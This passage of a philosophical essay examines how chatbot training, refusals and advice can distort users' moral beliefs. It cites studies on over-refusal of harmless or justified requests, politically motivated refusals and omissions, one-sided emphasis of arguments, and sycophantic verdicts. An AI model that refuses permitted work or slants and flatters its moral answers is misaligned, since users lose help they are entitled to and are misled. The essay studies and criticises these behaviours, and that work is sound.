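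This argument needs evidence of particular omissions. Models also learn from memoirs, journalism and research about care homes, so a model may have knowledge that its raters lack. A young rater can also recognize the importance of privacy when an answer mentions it. The argument would be strongest if care home residents regularly preferred answers that other raters rejected, and gave reasons that those raters accepted once they heard them. The disagreement would then reflect something the other raters had overlooked.

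Raters' working conditions could also cause errors. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* proposes that raters' psychological state affects their choices. If so, tired or anxious raters may be less reliable than the same people would be under better conditions. This is still a hypothesis, but if true, it would give Ana a reason for doubt that does not depend on the raters' nationality or age.

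Making the raters representative of the population would not necessarily solve the problem. Coyne distinguishes three roles for raters: extending the developers' own judgments to new cases, providing evidence about some matter, and exercising authority on behalf of the public. A pool that mirrors the population may have a better claim to authority, because it gives everyone a fairer say in how a chatbot behaves. But a fairer say doesn't guarantee a correct answer to Ana's question, which is whether moving her mother would be wrong.

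Coyne argues that when raters provide evidence about what is harmful, a wide range of experience matters more than proportional numbers. A representative pool might include very few care-home residents, and the majority would outvote them. Developers would have to recruit more residents or give their ratings more weight on questions about care homes. That could make the answer more accurate, even though the pool would be less representative.

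If Ana knows only that the raters were mostly young, her case may be what Yarandi, in *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, calls a gray case. In such cases, learning about an irrelevant influence doesn't justify giving up the belief, but it is worrying and gives the person a practical reason to investigate. Ana could ask residents of the care home what they wish their children had considered, and ask her mother what she is most afraid of losing. If their answers contain nothing she had overlooked, the raters' age should worry her less.

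### From raters to users' beliefs

None of these studies shows that the make-up of the rater pool changes users' moral beliefs. Santurkar, Christian, Ali and their colleagues measured models, not the people who use them. Lyu and colleagues' chatbots did change people's moral inclinations in experiments, but those chatbots got their moral theories from instructions, not from different raters. To test the effect directly, researchers could train copies of one model on different groups' ratings, randomly assign users to the copies, and compare the users' moral judgments before and after.

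Until researchers do this, the size of the effect can only be estimated. In the care-home example, changing the pool reduced how often the model gave answer 1 from about 60 to 12 percent. If 30 percent of users adopt whichever verdict they receive, the change would reduce the share of users who approve of the move by about 14 percentage points. But the example assumes that the two groups differ by 40 points and that training enlarges their disagreement. If both groups preferred answer 1 equally often, changing the pool would not affect what users believe.

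## Refusals and the moral arguments users do not hear

Raters and developers can train a model to favour one answer to a moral question, or to give no answer. A refusal can distort a user's moral beliefs even though it contains no verdict for her to adopt, because people draw conclusions from a refusal to answer. Suppose Ana asks a chatbot for the best argument that euthanasia is sometimes right, and it replies that it can't help with that. She may conclude that the view is shameful, or that nobody has a good argument for it.

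### What models withhold

A model can flatly refuse a request and offer nothing in its place. It can also give a hedged answer, which discusses the subject but takes no position or leaves out the part the user wanted. Or it may argue for one view but not its opposite, which a user will notice only if she asks for both. Laws and state censorship can produce any of these patterns, because a government can forbid a subject and leave developers to decide how their models avoid it.

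When a model refuses to explain the case for a moral view, it directly keeps moral arguments from the user. Refusing to help with an act does not directly do this, but researchers have mostly measured that kind of refusal.

Early tests looked for refusals of harmless requests. *XSTest* (2023) contains 250 safe prompts, such as a question about Harry Potter's criminal history, and 200 unsafe ones for contrast. Its results suggest that models refused safe prompts because they were too sensitive to certain words. *OR-Bench* (2024) extended the approach to 80,000 prompts. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) reports that, among 32 models, the safer ones also tended to refuse harmless requests more often, with a rank correlation of 0.89 (1 would mean identical rankings).

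Models also refuse some contested political questions. In *MillStone* (2025), Claude Opus 4 refused neutral prompts about reparations for slavery 74.4 percent of the time and about American socialism 76.7 percent of the time, possibly because Anthropic had trained it not to share political views.

An answer can include both sides of a question and still favor one. *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses* (2026) examines which arguments a response includes, which it puts first and how fully it develops each one. On 28 contested topics, all eight models gave more emphasis to arguments that were libertarian on social questions and left-wing on economic ones. A user who asked for both sides would have received them, but might have thought that one side had less to say.

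### How users read a refusal

Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, had 599 people evaluate a chatbot's responses to 18 factual questions. Depending on the group, the chatbot never, seldom or often refused. People were less satisfied with refusals than even with false answers, which they rated as less accurate than correct ones. They didn't rate the chatbot's answers as more accurate when it sometimes refused than when it never did, so they apparently didn't see refusal as a sign that it was careful about when to answer.

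This is slight evidence that people don't read much into a refusal. However, the questions avoided politics and religion, and the chatbot always said it was unable to answer rather than unwilling. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), every style of refusal lowered people's opinion of the chatbot, but partial answers lowered it less than half as much as outright refusals. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) reports that users generally prefer refusals that come with an explanation and an alternative.

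These findings concern satisfaction, trust and accuracy, not moral belief. It is hard to find experiments on whether a refusal makes people think a moral view is wrong or has no good arguments for it. Researchers could easily test this by randomly assigning people to receive a refusal, a hedged answer or a set of arguments about a contested question, then asking them what they believe and how strong they think the case for each side is. Until someone does this, we don't know what people actually conclude from a refusal, though we can say what they would be entitled to conclude.

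### Refusal as testimony

Testimony is a statement that people accept on the speaker's word. A refusal works as testimony if the user takes it to mean that what she asked about is wrong, and many refusals encourage this. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, sent 200 harmful requests to 16 models. Seventy percent of the refusals gave ethical or legal reasons against the act, 23 percent gave no reason, and only 6 percent cited the model's own rules. Even when a request concerned suicide or self-harm, about 40 percent of refusals presented it as wrong. All the requests were harmful, so these figures don't show how models decline ordinary moral questions.

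How much weight such testimony deserves depends on whether models refuse less often when the act is justified, which is what the insensitivity test checks. Pattison and colleagues ran a version of this test with 1,290 invented requests for help breaking a rule. In the control cases, the rule was fair and applied fairly. In the others, the user had a good reason to break the rule, for instance because it was absurd or came from a body with no authority to impose it. Across 18 model configurations, models withheld the help in about 96 percent of the control cases and 75 percent of the others. These figures include replies that offered sympathy or suggested legal channels instead of the help requested.

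Suppose Ana thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a rule at her mother's care home deserves obedience, and she asks a model to help her break it. Models helped in about 4 percent of the control cases, where the rule did deserve obedience, and in 25 percent of the others. On these figures, a refusal should raise her confidence that the rule deserves obedience to only about 56 percent (96 divided by 171). Receiving help should change her confidence more, lowering it to about 15 percent.

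Some of the refusals were separately justified because the help could have been dangerous in itself. But where an automatic check found no such danger, models still refused 59.6 percent of the requests that had a good reason behind them. A model also can't verify a user's story, so it may reasonably be cautious about a one-sided account of an unfair landlord. A refusal made for that reason can be justified, but it isn't a judgment about the rule.

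In 56.5 percent of refusals where the user had a good reason to break the rule, the model still discussed whether the rule deserved to be obeyed. The true figure is probably lower, because the automated judge found such discussion more often than human reviewers did. Users who read such a discussion can weigh the reasons themselves and needn't assume that the refusal settles the moral question.

### The argument from silence

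Ana might instead reason that a chatbot trained on so much writing could give her a good argument for euthanasia if there were one. Since it gave her none, she might conclude that there probably isn't one. The philosopher Sanford Goldberg examines this kind of reasoning in his chapter *If that were true I would have heard about it by now* (2011).

*How Racial Injustice Undermines News Sources and News-Based Inferences* sets out his conditions for gaining knowledge in this way with the example of Victoria, who works in Manhattan and overhears that Canada has declared war on the United States. She rejects the claim because newspapers would have reported it. This gives her knowledge only if there is a source that tends to report such things, reliably discovers and publishes them, and has had enough time to do so. She must also have come across no report, and it must be true that she would have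 seen one if it existed.

The same paper describes a case where the reasoning fails. Jim, a white worker in 1980s Detroit, hears that the police keep stopping black drivers for no good reason. He dismisses this because he hasn't seen it in the *Detroit Free Press*. In the example, the claim is true, but racial injustice keeps the newspapers from reliably reporting such things. *The epistemology of absence-based inference* (Pedersen and Kallestrup 2013) develops Goldberg's account. On their view, a person can rely on a source's silence if, for most claims in the area, the source gives her evidence for a claim when and only when the claim is true.

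Ana's chatbot fails this condition if it avoids euthanasia whatever the quality of the arguments. Suppose it never offers an argument when no good one exists, but also stays silent on 90 percent of topics of this kind when good arguments do exist. Then

probability of silence if there is no good argument / probability of silence if there is one = 1 / 0.9 ≈ 1.1.

The chatbot's silence favours the conclusion that there is no good argument by only about 1.1 to 1, so it should raise Ana's confidence in that conclusion from 50 percent to about 53 percent. If she wrongly assumes that the chatbot stays silent on only 20 percent of topics that have good arguments, she will treat its silence as favouring that conclusion by 5 to 1, and her confidence will rise to about 83 percent, which is 30 points too high.

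Even a ratio of 1.1 to 1 may be too high. A developer who wants to avoid controversy will keep a model off subjects on which thoughtful people disagree, and those subjects often have good arguments on both sides. If the model were silent on 90 percent of topics with good arguments and 60 percent of topics without them, its silence should lower Ana's confidence that there is no good argument from 50 to 40 percent.

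A flat refusal at least shows Ana that she hasn't heard the arguments. If the chatbot had written a fluent page about euthanasia and left out the best argument for it, she would have had no sign that anything was missing.

### Danger, law and reputation

A refusal can be justified and still not be evidence about whether a moral view is true. The danger of explaining how to make a nerve agent is relevant to whether anyone should help with it, but not to whether a country may keep chemical weapons to deter an attack. If a model also declined to give arguments about deterrence because the question mentioned nerve agents, the user would learn nothing from the refusal about whether those arguments are sound.

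Refusals that depend on legal risk are more likely to be off-track, because a government may forbid a subject to protect itself. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked models for help with lawful, non-violent political activities, such as organizing a petition. They changed only the names of the cities and the word for the government, to set the same request in China, a foreign democracy or an invented place. The table shows how often models refused in English.

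| Models | China | Foreign democracy | Invented place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four American models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

The country is relevant to whether a model should help, since organizing a petition may be riskier in China than in Canada. But the extra risk doesn't make petitioning wrong, so a user who takes the refusal as moral disapproval is mistaken.

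The Chinese models also refused requests that opposed the government more often than requests that supported it, at 41.7 percent versus 23.6 percent when the request was only to express an opinion. In Chinese, they refused outright less often than in English and deflected more, for example by sending the user to official channels. Deflections made up 23 percent of answers in Chinese and 2 percent in English, so counting only outright refusals would miss much of what Chinese speakers encounter.

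China's 2023 rules on generative AI require models to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibit content that undermines national unity or social stability. By November 2025, 611 services had completed the registration the rules require before a public launch, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models. When asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused 10 to 60 percent of the questions, and the other five refused at most 2.8 percent. The gap was much smaller on less sensitive questions. The Chinese model that refused least was based on a version released before the rules took effect.

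Neither study proves that the law caused the refusals. Training text and general caution may also contribute, and Chinese law doesn't easily explain why American models refused more requests about China. Some refusals may not be deliberate. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) found that models from Chinese companies refused more questions about Chinese political figures than about others, but it counted as refusals some replies in which the model didn't know who the person was.

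Pan and Xu also found answers that could lead users to argue from silence. When asked about internet censorship, one Chinese model replied that the government manages the internet according to law, and didn't mention the system that blocks foreign websites. Pan and Xu point out that people who already know about a subject lose little from such answers, but people asking in order to learn may not realize anything is missing.

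There is less evidence about reputational risk. A company might stop its chatbot from discussing abortion because any answer would anger some customers. Their anger would depend on how strongly they feel rather than on which side has better arguments, so this motive would be off-track too.

Developers also have little incentive to correct models that refuse too often. A harmful answer can lead to a lawsuit or a scandal, while a user who never hears an argument rarely knows to complain. Tests such as *OR-Bench* penalize unnecessary refusals, but only when the request is safe. Pattison and colleagues point out that these tests can't detect a refusal to help someone break an unjust rule.

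The size test is harder for a debunking argument to pass, because a refusal often leaves the user believing what she believed before, and she can look for arguments elsewhere. A refusal is more likely to be the main basis of a belief if she had no opinion and asks nobody else. Pattison and colleagues worry that other sources may shrink, because advice on dealing with unjust rules has accumulated in public forums, which will stop growing if people take their questions to chatbots instead.

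### Whether chatbots should decline to take moral stances

Some people want chatbots to be more reserved about moral questions. Krügel and colleagues, for example, proposed that chatbots decline questions that call for a moral stance. A chatbot that declines to give Ana a verdict can't give her a flattering one, or one that would reverse if she worded her question differently. People often follow recommendations that come without reasons, so withholding the recommendation would remove an influence on their beliefs.

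A chatbot can give Ana arguments to weigh without giving a verdict she could defer to. It could still emphasize one side, so withholding a verdict wouldn't make it neutral. A balanced list of arguments can also mislead someone who asks whether slavery was wrong, because she may conclude that informed people still disagree about it. Developers would therefore have to decide which moral questions are settled, and the same raters, laws and commercial pressures could influence that decision.

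When a developer stops a chatbot from discussing a subject, the chatbot could tell the user that it is following a company rule or a law and has not judged the arguments. Ana would then have less reason to infer from its refusal that it disapproves of euthanasia or that the case for euthanasia is weak.

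## How much doubt falls on one person's belief

Experiments can show that advice changed a group's verdicts without showing whose verdicts it changed. Suppose Ana reads advice in favour of an act and then approves of it. In an experiment, 60 percent of people who read the same advice approved, compared with 40 percent of those who read advice against the act. The advice had an effect, but many of the 60 percent would have approved after reading either piece of advice, and Ana may be one of them.

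### The share of verdicts that depend on the advice

Epidemiologists face the same problem when they ask whether a chemical caused one worker's illness. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, define the probability of necessity as the chance that an outcome would not have happened without a cause, given that both happened. If *p*₁ is the share of people who approve after favourable advice and *p*₀ the share who approve after contrary advice, then

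share of approvals that depend on the advice = (*p*₁ − *p*₀) / *p*₁.

In the example, this is (0.6 − 0.4) / 0.6, or a third. Of every 60 people who approved, 40 would have approved whichever advice they received, and 20 approved only because the advice was favourable.

The formula assumes that the two groups are alike apart from the advice, which random assignment normally ensures. It also assumes that advice never leads anyone to do the opposite of what it recommends. Suppose that 60 people in 100 follow the advice and the other 40 do the opposite. The experiment would give the same 60 and 40 percent, yet every approval would depend on the advice. Tian and Pearl show that without the second assumption, the formula gives only a minimum. With these percentages, the true share could be anything from a third to 100 percent.

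Krügel and colleagues published the proportions needed to apply the formula to Footbridge. In both their experiments, they attributed some of ChatGPT's advice to a "moral advisor".

| Experiment and supposed adviser | Approved after favourable advice | Approved after contrary advice | Share of approvals that depend on the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022, ChatGPT | 63% | 25% | 60% |
| December 2022, moral advisor | 72% | 17% | 76% |
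| May 2023, ChatGPT, with argument | 70% | 27% | 61% |
| May 2023, ChatGPT, no argument | 77% | 23% | 70% |
| May 2023, moral advisor, with argument | 75% | 18% | 76% |

In every row, someone who approved after favourable advice would more likely than not have disapproved after contrary advice. These shares may be too high because both analyses excluded people who couldn't afterwards identify their adviser and the advice. Excluding them could also have made the groups less alike than random assignment had made them.

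The formula compares two kinds of advice, which is the right comparison if different wording could have reversed the chatbot's advice. To learn whether she would have approved without consulting a chatbot, Ana needs a different *p*₀, the share of people who approve without advice. If that share is 50 percent in the first example, only a sixth of the approvals depend on reading the favourable advice.

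A no-advice group can also show which verdicts we have reason to doubt. Krügel and colleagues had no such group, but suppose that 30 percent of their participants would have approved of the push without advice. Then, in the third row, about 57 percent of approvals after favourable advice depended on reading that advice. Only about 4 percent of disapprovals after contrary advice did, because 73 percent disapproved and 70 percent would have done so anyway. If we compare only the two kinds of advice, the verdicts look almost equally doubtful, at 61 percent for approvals and 59 percent for disapprovals.

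We can't simply use the 22.5 percent approval that Ikeda found among people given no advice as a baseline for Americans. It comes from a small Japanese sample, and it is lower than the 27 percent of Americans who approved of pushing after advice against it. Using it as the baseline would imply that advice against pushing made Americans more willing to push.

Even a correct share is an average across people. Suppose half the people in the first example had already made up their minds and split evenly whatever advice they read, while the other half approved 70 percent of the time after favourable advice and 30 percent after contrary advice. The overall approval rates would still be 60 and 40 percent, but the advice would account for none of the approvals among the decided and 57 percent of those among the undecided. If Ana was undecided, she should use the 57 percent figure. The calculation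 also requires a yes-or-no verdict, although *Identifying and bounding the probability of necessity for causes of effects* (2024) extends it to ordered ratings, such as how wrong an act is from 1 to 7.

### Memory and records

Ana may not be able to settle the matter by asking herself whether the chatbot changed her mind, because her answer could be wrong. Most of Krügel and colleagues' participants thought the advice had made no difference, and many of them were probably mistaken. Kumar and May point out that people can't discover all the influences on their moral beliefs by introspection, and that the reasons they consciously endorse may be rationalizations.

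Failing to notice any pressure is also weak evidence that there was none. Participants in Teng and colleagues' study did not realize that one chatbot was trying to change their moral ratings, and they rated it as no more convincing than the chatbot in the control conversations.

A saved conversation is more useful than memory for checking how Ana worded her question, whether the chatbot gave reasons, and whether a consideration she now regards as her own first appeared in its reply. If she began by writing that she felt she should apologize, the conversation also records her earlier view. But many people ask without saying what they think, and a saved conversation doesn't include anything that happened afterward.

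She could fill this gap by writing down her verdict, her confidence and her reasons before she asks. If she then changed her mind, the chatbot might not be the cause, since thinking for longer could have had the same effect. To separate the two, she could toss a coin for each of many questions to decide whether to consult the chatbot or think alone. If she changed her mind much more often after consulting the chatbot, she would have evidence about her own susceptibility, not just the average participant's. She would need dozens of questions to detect anything but a large difference.

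### When a belief rests on the model

*Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt, 2026) proposes that a person has offloaded a belief to a model when they adopt the belief because of what the model wrote, reason or act on it, and continue to do so over time. In the paper's example, a user asks for help wording a message to a romantic partner. The model supplies the wording but also suggests that the partner was inconsiderate. The user concludes that the partner doesn't respect them, starts an argument, and makes later decisions about the relationship based on that belief.

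Guingrich and colleagues contrast this with delegation, in which a person has the model collect arguments and decides for herself what to believe. A person goes beyond delegation if she endorses a claim mainly because the model did, or keeps believing it because the model keeps affirming it. She may meet the first condition without noticing, because it concerns what caused the belief, and a belief caused by the model can still feel like her own.

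These conditions don't match what a debunking argument needs. The first requires only that the model's output be a "non-trivial causal factor" in the belief, not its main basis, so some offloaded beliefs would still be justified after the person learned that the model was unreliable. A belief that rests entirely on a chatbot's word can also be unjustified before anyone acts on it. Action and persistence matter more to how much harm a bad belief does and how hard it is to undo than to whether it is justified.

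Guingrich and colleagues also describe a cascade, in which an offloaded belief changes other beliefs connected to it. If Ana concludes that she did nothing wrong, she may infer that her friend is oversensitive, and then read the friend's next message as unfair. If she later doubts the first belief, she should also doubt the others to the extent that they depend on it.

Independent support for a belief limits how far a person's confidence should fall. Suppose a mutual friend who has heard both sides also thinks Ana did nothing wrong, and that this alone would justify 75 percent confidence. The chatbot's agreement raised her confidence to 85 percent. If she learns that its agreement is no evidence at all, she should go back to 75 percent, not 50. But if she found the friend's reasons convincing only because the chatbot had already persuaded her, her confidence should fall below 75 percent.

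### Evidence from real conversations

Guingrich and colleagues give a conceptual account and do not measure how often people offload beliefs. The nearest evidence is Sharma and colleagues' study of 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. One of their measures, "value judgment distortion potential", covers conversations in which users hand moral judgments over to Claude. In a mild case, a user sometimes asks for Claude's opinion but keeps the final say. In a moderate case, a user might regularly ask Claude to decide what is right, or whether they are a good person. In a severe case, a user systematically hands over moral judgment, for instance by telling Claude that they trust only its ethical guidance.

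Anthropic's summary of the study gives rates of about 1 in 70 conversations for mild cases, 1 in 210 for moderate ones and 1 in 2,100 for severe ones. At that last rate, 100 million chatbot conversations a day would include about 48,000 severe cases.

The rates are low partly because most conversations have little to do with morality. About 40 percent involved software development. In Anthropic's later study of personal guidance, users asked what they should do in their own lives in about 38,000 of 639,000 conversations, or 6 percent. If the share was similar in December, and if every moderate or severe case occurred in a conversation of this kind, about 9 percent of such conversations would have contained one. This is only a rough upper limit, because the two studies drew their samples differently.

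The sycophancy rate also varies by subject. In a passage quoted on the programmer Willison's blog (2026), the guidance study reports a rate of 38 percent for conversations about spirituality, compared with 9 percent overall. Someone deciding how far to trust an answer should use the rate for her kind of question if she can find one.

Sharma and colleagues examined the moderate and severe cases more closely, using summaries of nearly 7,900 conversations. Users almost always asked for the moral verdicts and rarely objected to them. Claude most often judged someone's character, and its most common subjects were people in the user's life.

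The study does not show how many of these users changed their beliefs. Sharma and colleagues looked for signs that harm had occurred, such as a user expressing regret. They found signs that users had adopted false beliefs about the world in 0.048 percent of conversations, and signs of actions that didn't fit the user's values in 0.018 percent. They found no distorted value judgments, but this is weak evidence that none occurred, because they could detect one only if the user recognized it and mentioned it in the same conversation. In a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated, they did report cases of distorted value judgment, and these received fewer positive ratings than average.

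The classifications are also imprecise. Another Claude model made them, and more than 95 percent of its ratings fell within one level of a human's on a four-level scale. By that measure, a case that the model rated severe and a human rated moderate counts as agreement. The study covered only Claude, and other chatbots and their users may behave differently.

The most important limit for debunking arguments is the standard Sharma and colleagues apply. They call a value judgment distorted if it doesn't fit the person's own values, whether or not it came from an off-track process. By this standard, a cruel person's cruel verdict may count as undistorted because it fits his values. The rates therefore show how often people hand moral judgments to Claude, but not how many unjustified beliefs result.

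### Suspending judgment or lowering confidence

On Kumar and May's account, a person should suspend judgment if a defective process was the main basis of her belief, but need only re-examine the belief if the process was a minor cause. Since she often can't tell which applies, she can weigh the two possibilities.

Suppose that people who would give the same verdict whichever advice they read are right 70 percent of the time. People whose verdict depends on the advice are right 50 percent of the time, because the advice could just as easily have favored the opposite verdict. If a third of approvals depend on the advice, someone who approved should be about 63 percent confident (⅔ × 70 + ⅓ × 50). If 61 percent do, as in one of the Footbridge conditions, she should be about 58 percent confident, which is close to suspending judgment. If she finds an old message showing that she held the same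 view before she read the advice, she can be about 70 percent confident again.

These figures apply to Ana only as a typical member of a group. Re-examining the belief lets her use what she knows about the case itself. She can reread the conversation, ignore the chatbot's verdict, and check whether each reason it gave is true and what her friend would say in reply. This might justify more confidence than she began with, or reverse her view.

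### Checking two verdicts against each other

This re-examination can follow Kumar and May's positive proposal, which starts from consistency reasoning, the practice of treating like cases alike. In their example, Dana tries to persuade Frank that factory farming is wrong because it harms animals in ways similar to dog fighting, which he condemns. Frank can change his mind about one of the two practices or point to a morally relevant difference between them.

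Psychological evidence can show that the difference Frank cites between dog fighting and factory farming isn't why he judges them differently. Suppose he learns that he does so only because dogs are familiar to him and farm animals are not. Familiarity doesn't matter morally here, so he has no good reason to treat the two practices differently. If he has stronger independent reasons to condemn dog fighting than to accept factory farming, he should change his view of factory farming. This argument targets only one pair of beliefs, so it avoids the debunker's dilemma.

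We can apply the same method to Ana. Suppose her brother once told their aunt that Ana had lost her job. He meant well and didn't know it was a secret. Ana asked the chatbot about it at the time and came to believe that he had wronged her. She now believes that she did not wrong her friend, although she too passed on bad news, meant well and didn't know it was a secret.

She should first look for a relevant difference. Perhaps her brother had more reason to suspect that the news was private, or the aunt was likely to spread it. If she finds nothing, the chatbot may have sided with her both times because she was the one telling the story. She can test this in new conversations by describing her brother's act from his point of view and her own act from her friend's. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that changing the narrator's perspective often changed models' verdicts, so one reversal could be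 noise. She should therefore repeat each version several times. If the chatbot keeps siding with whoever tells the story, she has good evidence that an irrelevant difference explains her two beliefs.

At least one of her two verdicts is then unjustified, but she can't tell which from the inconsistency alone. She could decide that she wronged her friend, or she could forgive her brother. Suppose she had worked out, before consulting any chatbot, that people should ask before passing on someone else's bad news. Her verdict on her brother then has support that her verdict on herself lacks, and she should probably conclude that she owes her friend an apology. She should also consider whether she accepted that principle only because she was angry with her brother.

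### When the same model has shaped the check

A consistency check works only if the verdict used for comparison is sound, and the chatbot may have influenced that verdict too. Suppose that many conversations with it have led Ana to believe that good intentions excuse almost anything. She will excuse both herself and her brother, and so pass the check even if both verdicts are wrong. This is a realistic worry because the chatbots in Lyu and colleagues' experiment shifted people's general moral inclinations, not just single verdicts.

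The problem resembles Rini's regress, but it affects only judgments that the model has influenced. It weakens the comparison as a check without making it useless. Suppose a sound comparison would expose 60 percent of mistaken beliefs and never reject a correct one. Passing it should raise Ana's confidence from 50 percent to about 71 percent. If there is an even chance that the model has shaped the comparison so that it exposes nothing, the comparison has only a 30 percent chance of exposing a mistaken belief, and passing it should raise her confidence to about 59 percent.

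Failing the consistency check is still informative. Inconsistencies tend to be harder to see when a model pushes all of a person's verdicts in one direction, so any that still appear deserve attention.

Ana can also choose comparisons that the model is less likely to have affected. She might use an opinion she recorded before she began consulting chatbots, or a case so clear that no conversation is likely to have changed her view of it, such as reading a friend's diary aloud at a party. She could describe both disclosures to someone who seldom uses chatbots. That person will have biases too, but they are less likely to match hers.

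### When the earlier belief had worse causes

Learning that a chatbot's influence was unreliable does not show that a person's earlier belief was right. Suppose Ana's parents blamed her for every quarrel of her childhood, and this made her feel sure that she had wronged her friend. A chatbot then persuaded her that she had done nothing wrong, but she later learned that it clears nearly everyone. She should stop relying on its verdict, but she has no reason to return to her parents'. They would have blamed her whatever she did, so their verdict is as uninformative as the chatbot's.

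Comparing beliefs before and after a conversation can hide this problem, because we may easily assume the first belief was undistorted. Sharma and colleagues' standard has a similar weakness. They hold that an AI risks disempowering users when it substitutes its value judgments for theirs, even if the aim is good. But if a user's values came from a prejudiced upbringing, the substitution might bring the user closer to the truth.

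Beliefs based on human advice can also depend on chance. In both of Krügel and colleagues' experiments, when participants thought reasoned advice came from a moral advisor, about 76 percent of approvals depended on which advice they happened to read. The share was no larger when they knew the advice came from ChatGPT. Someone who discards every opinion she got from a chatbot may therefore be no better off if she keeps all those she got from a confident relative.

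An older belief sometimes deserves more trust. If a person has held it for years, acted on it and listened to the people it affected, she has had chances to find out if it was wrong, which she hasn't had with a belief she formed in a conversation last night. But a belief's age is a reason to trust it only if somebody could have corrected it, and Ana's parents never told her that a quarrel was not her fault.
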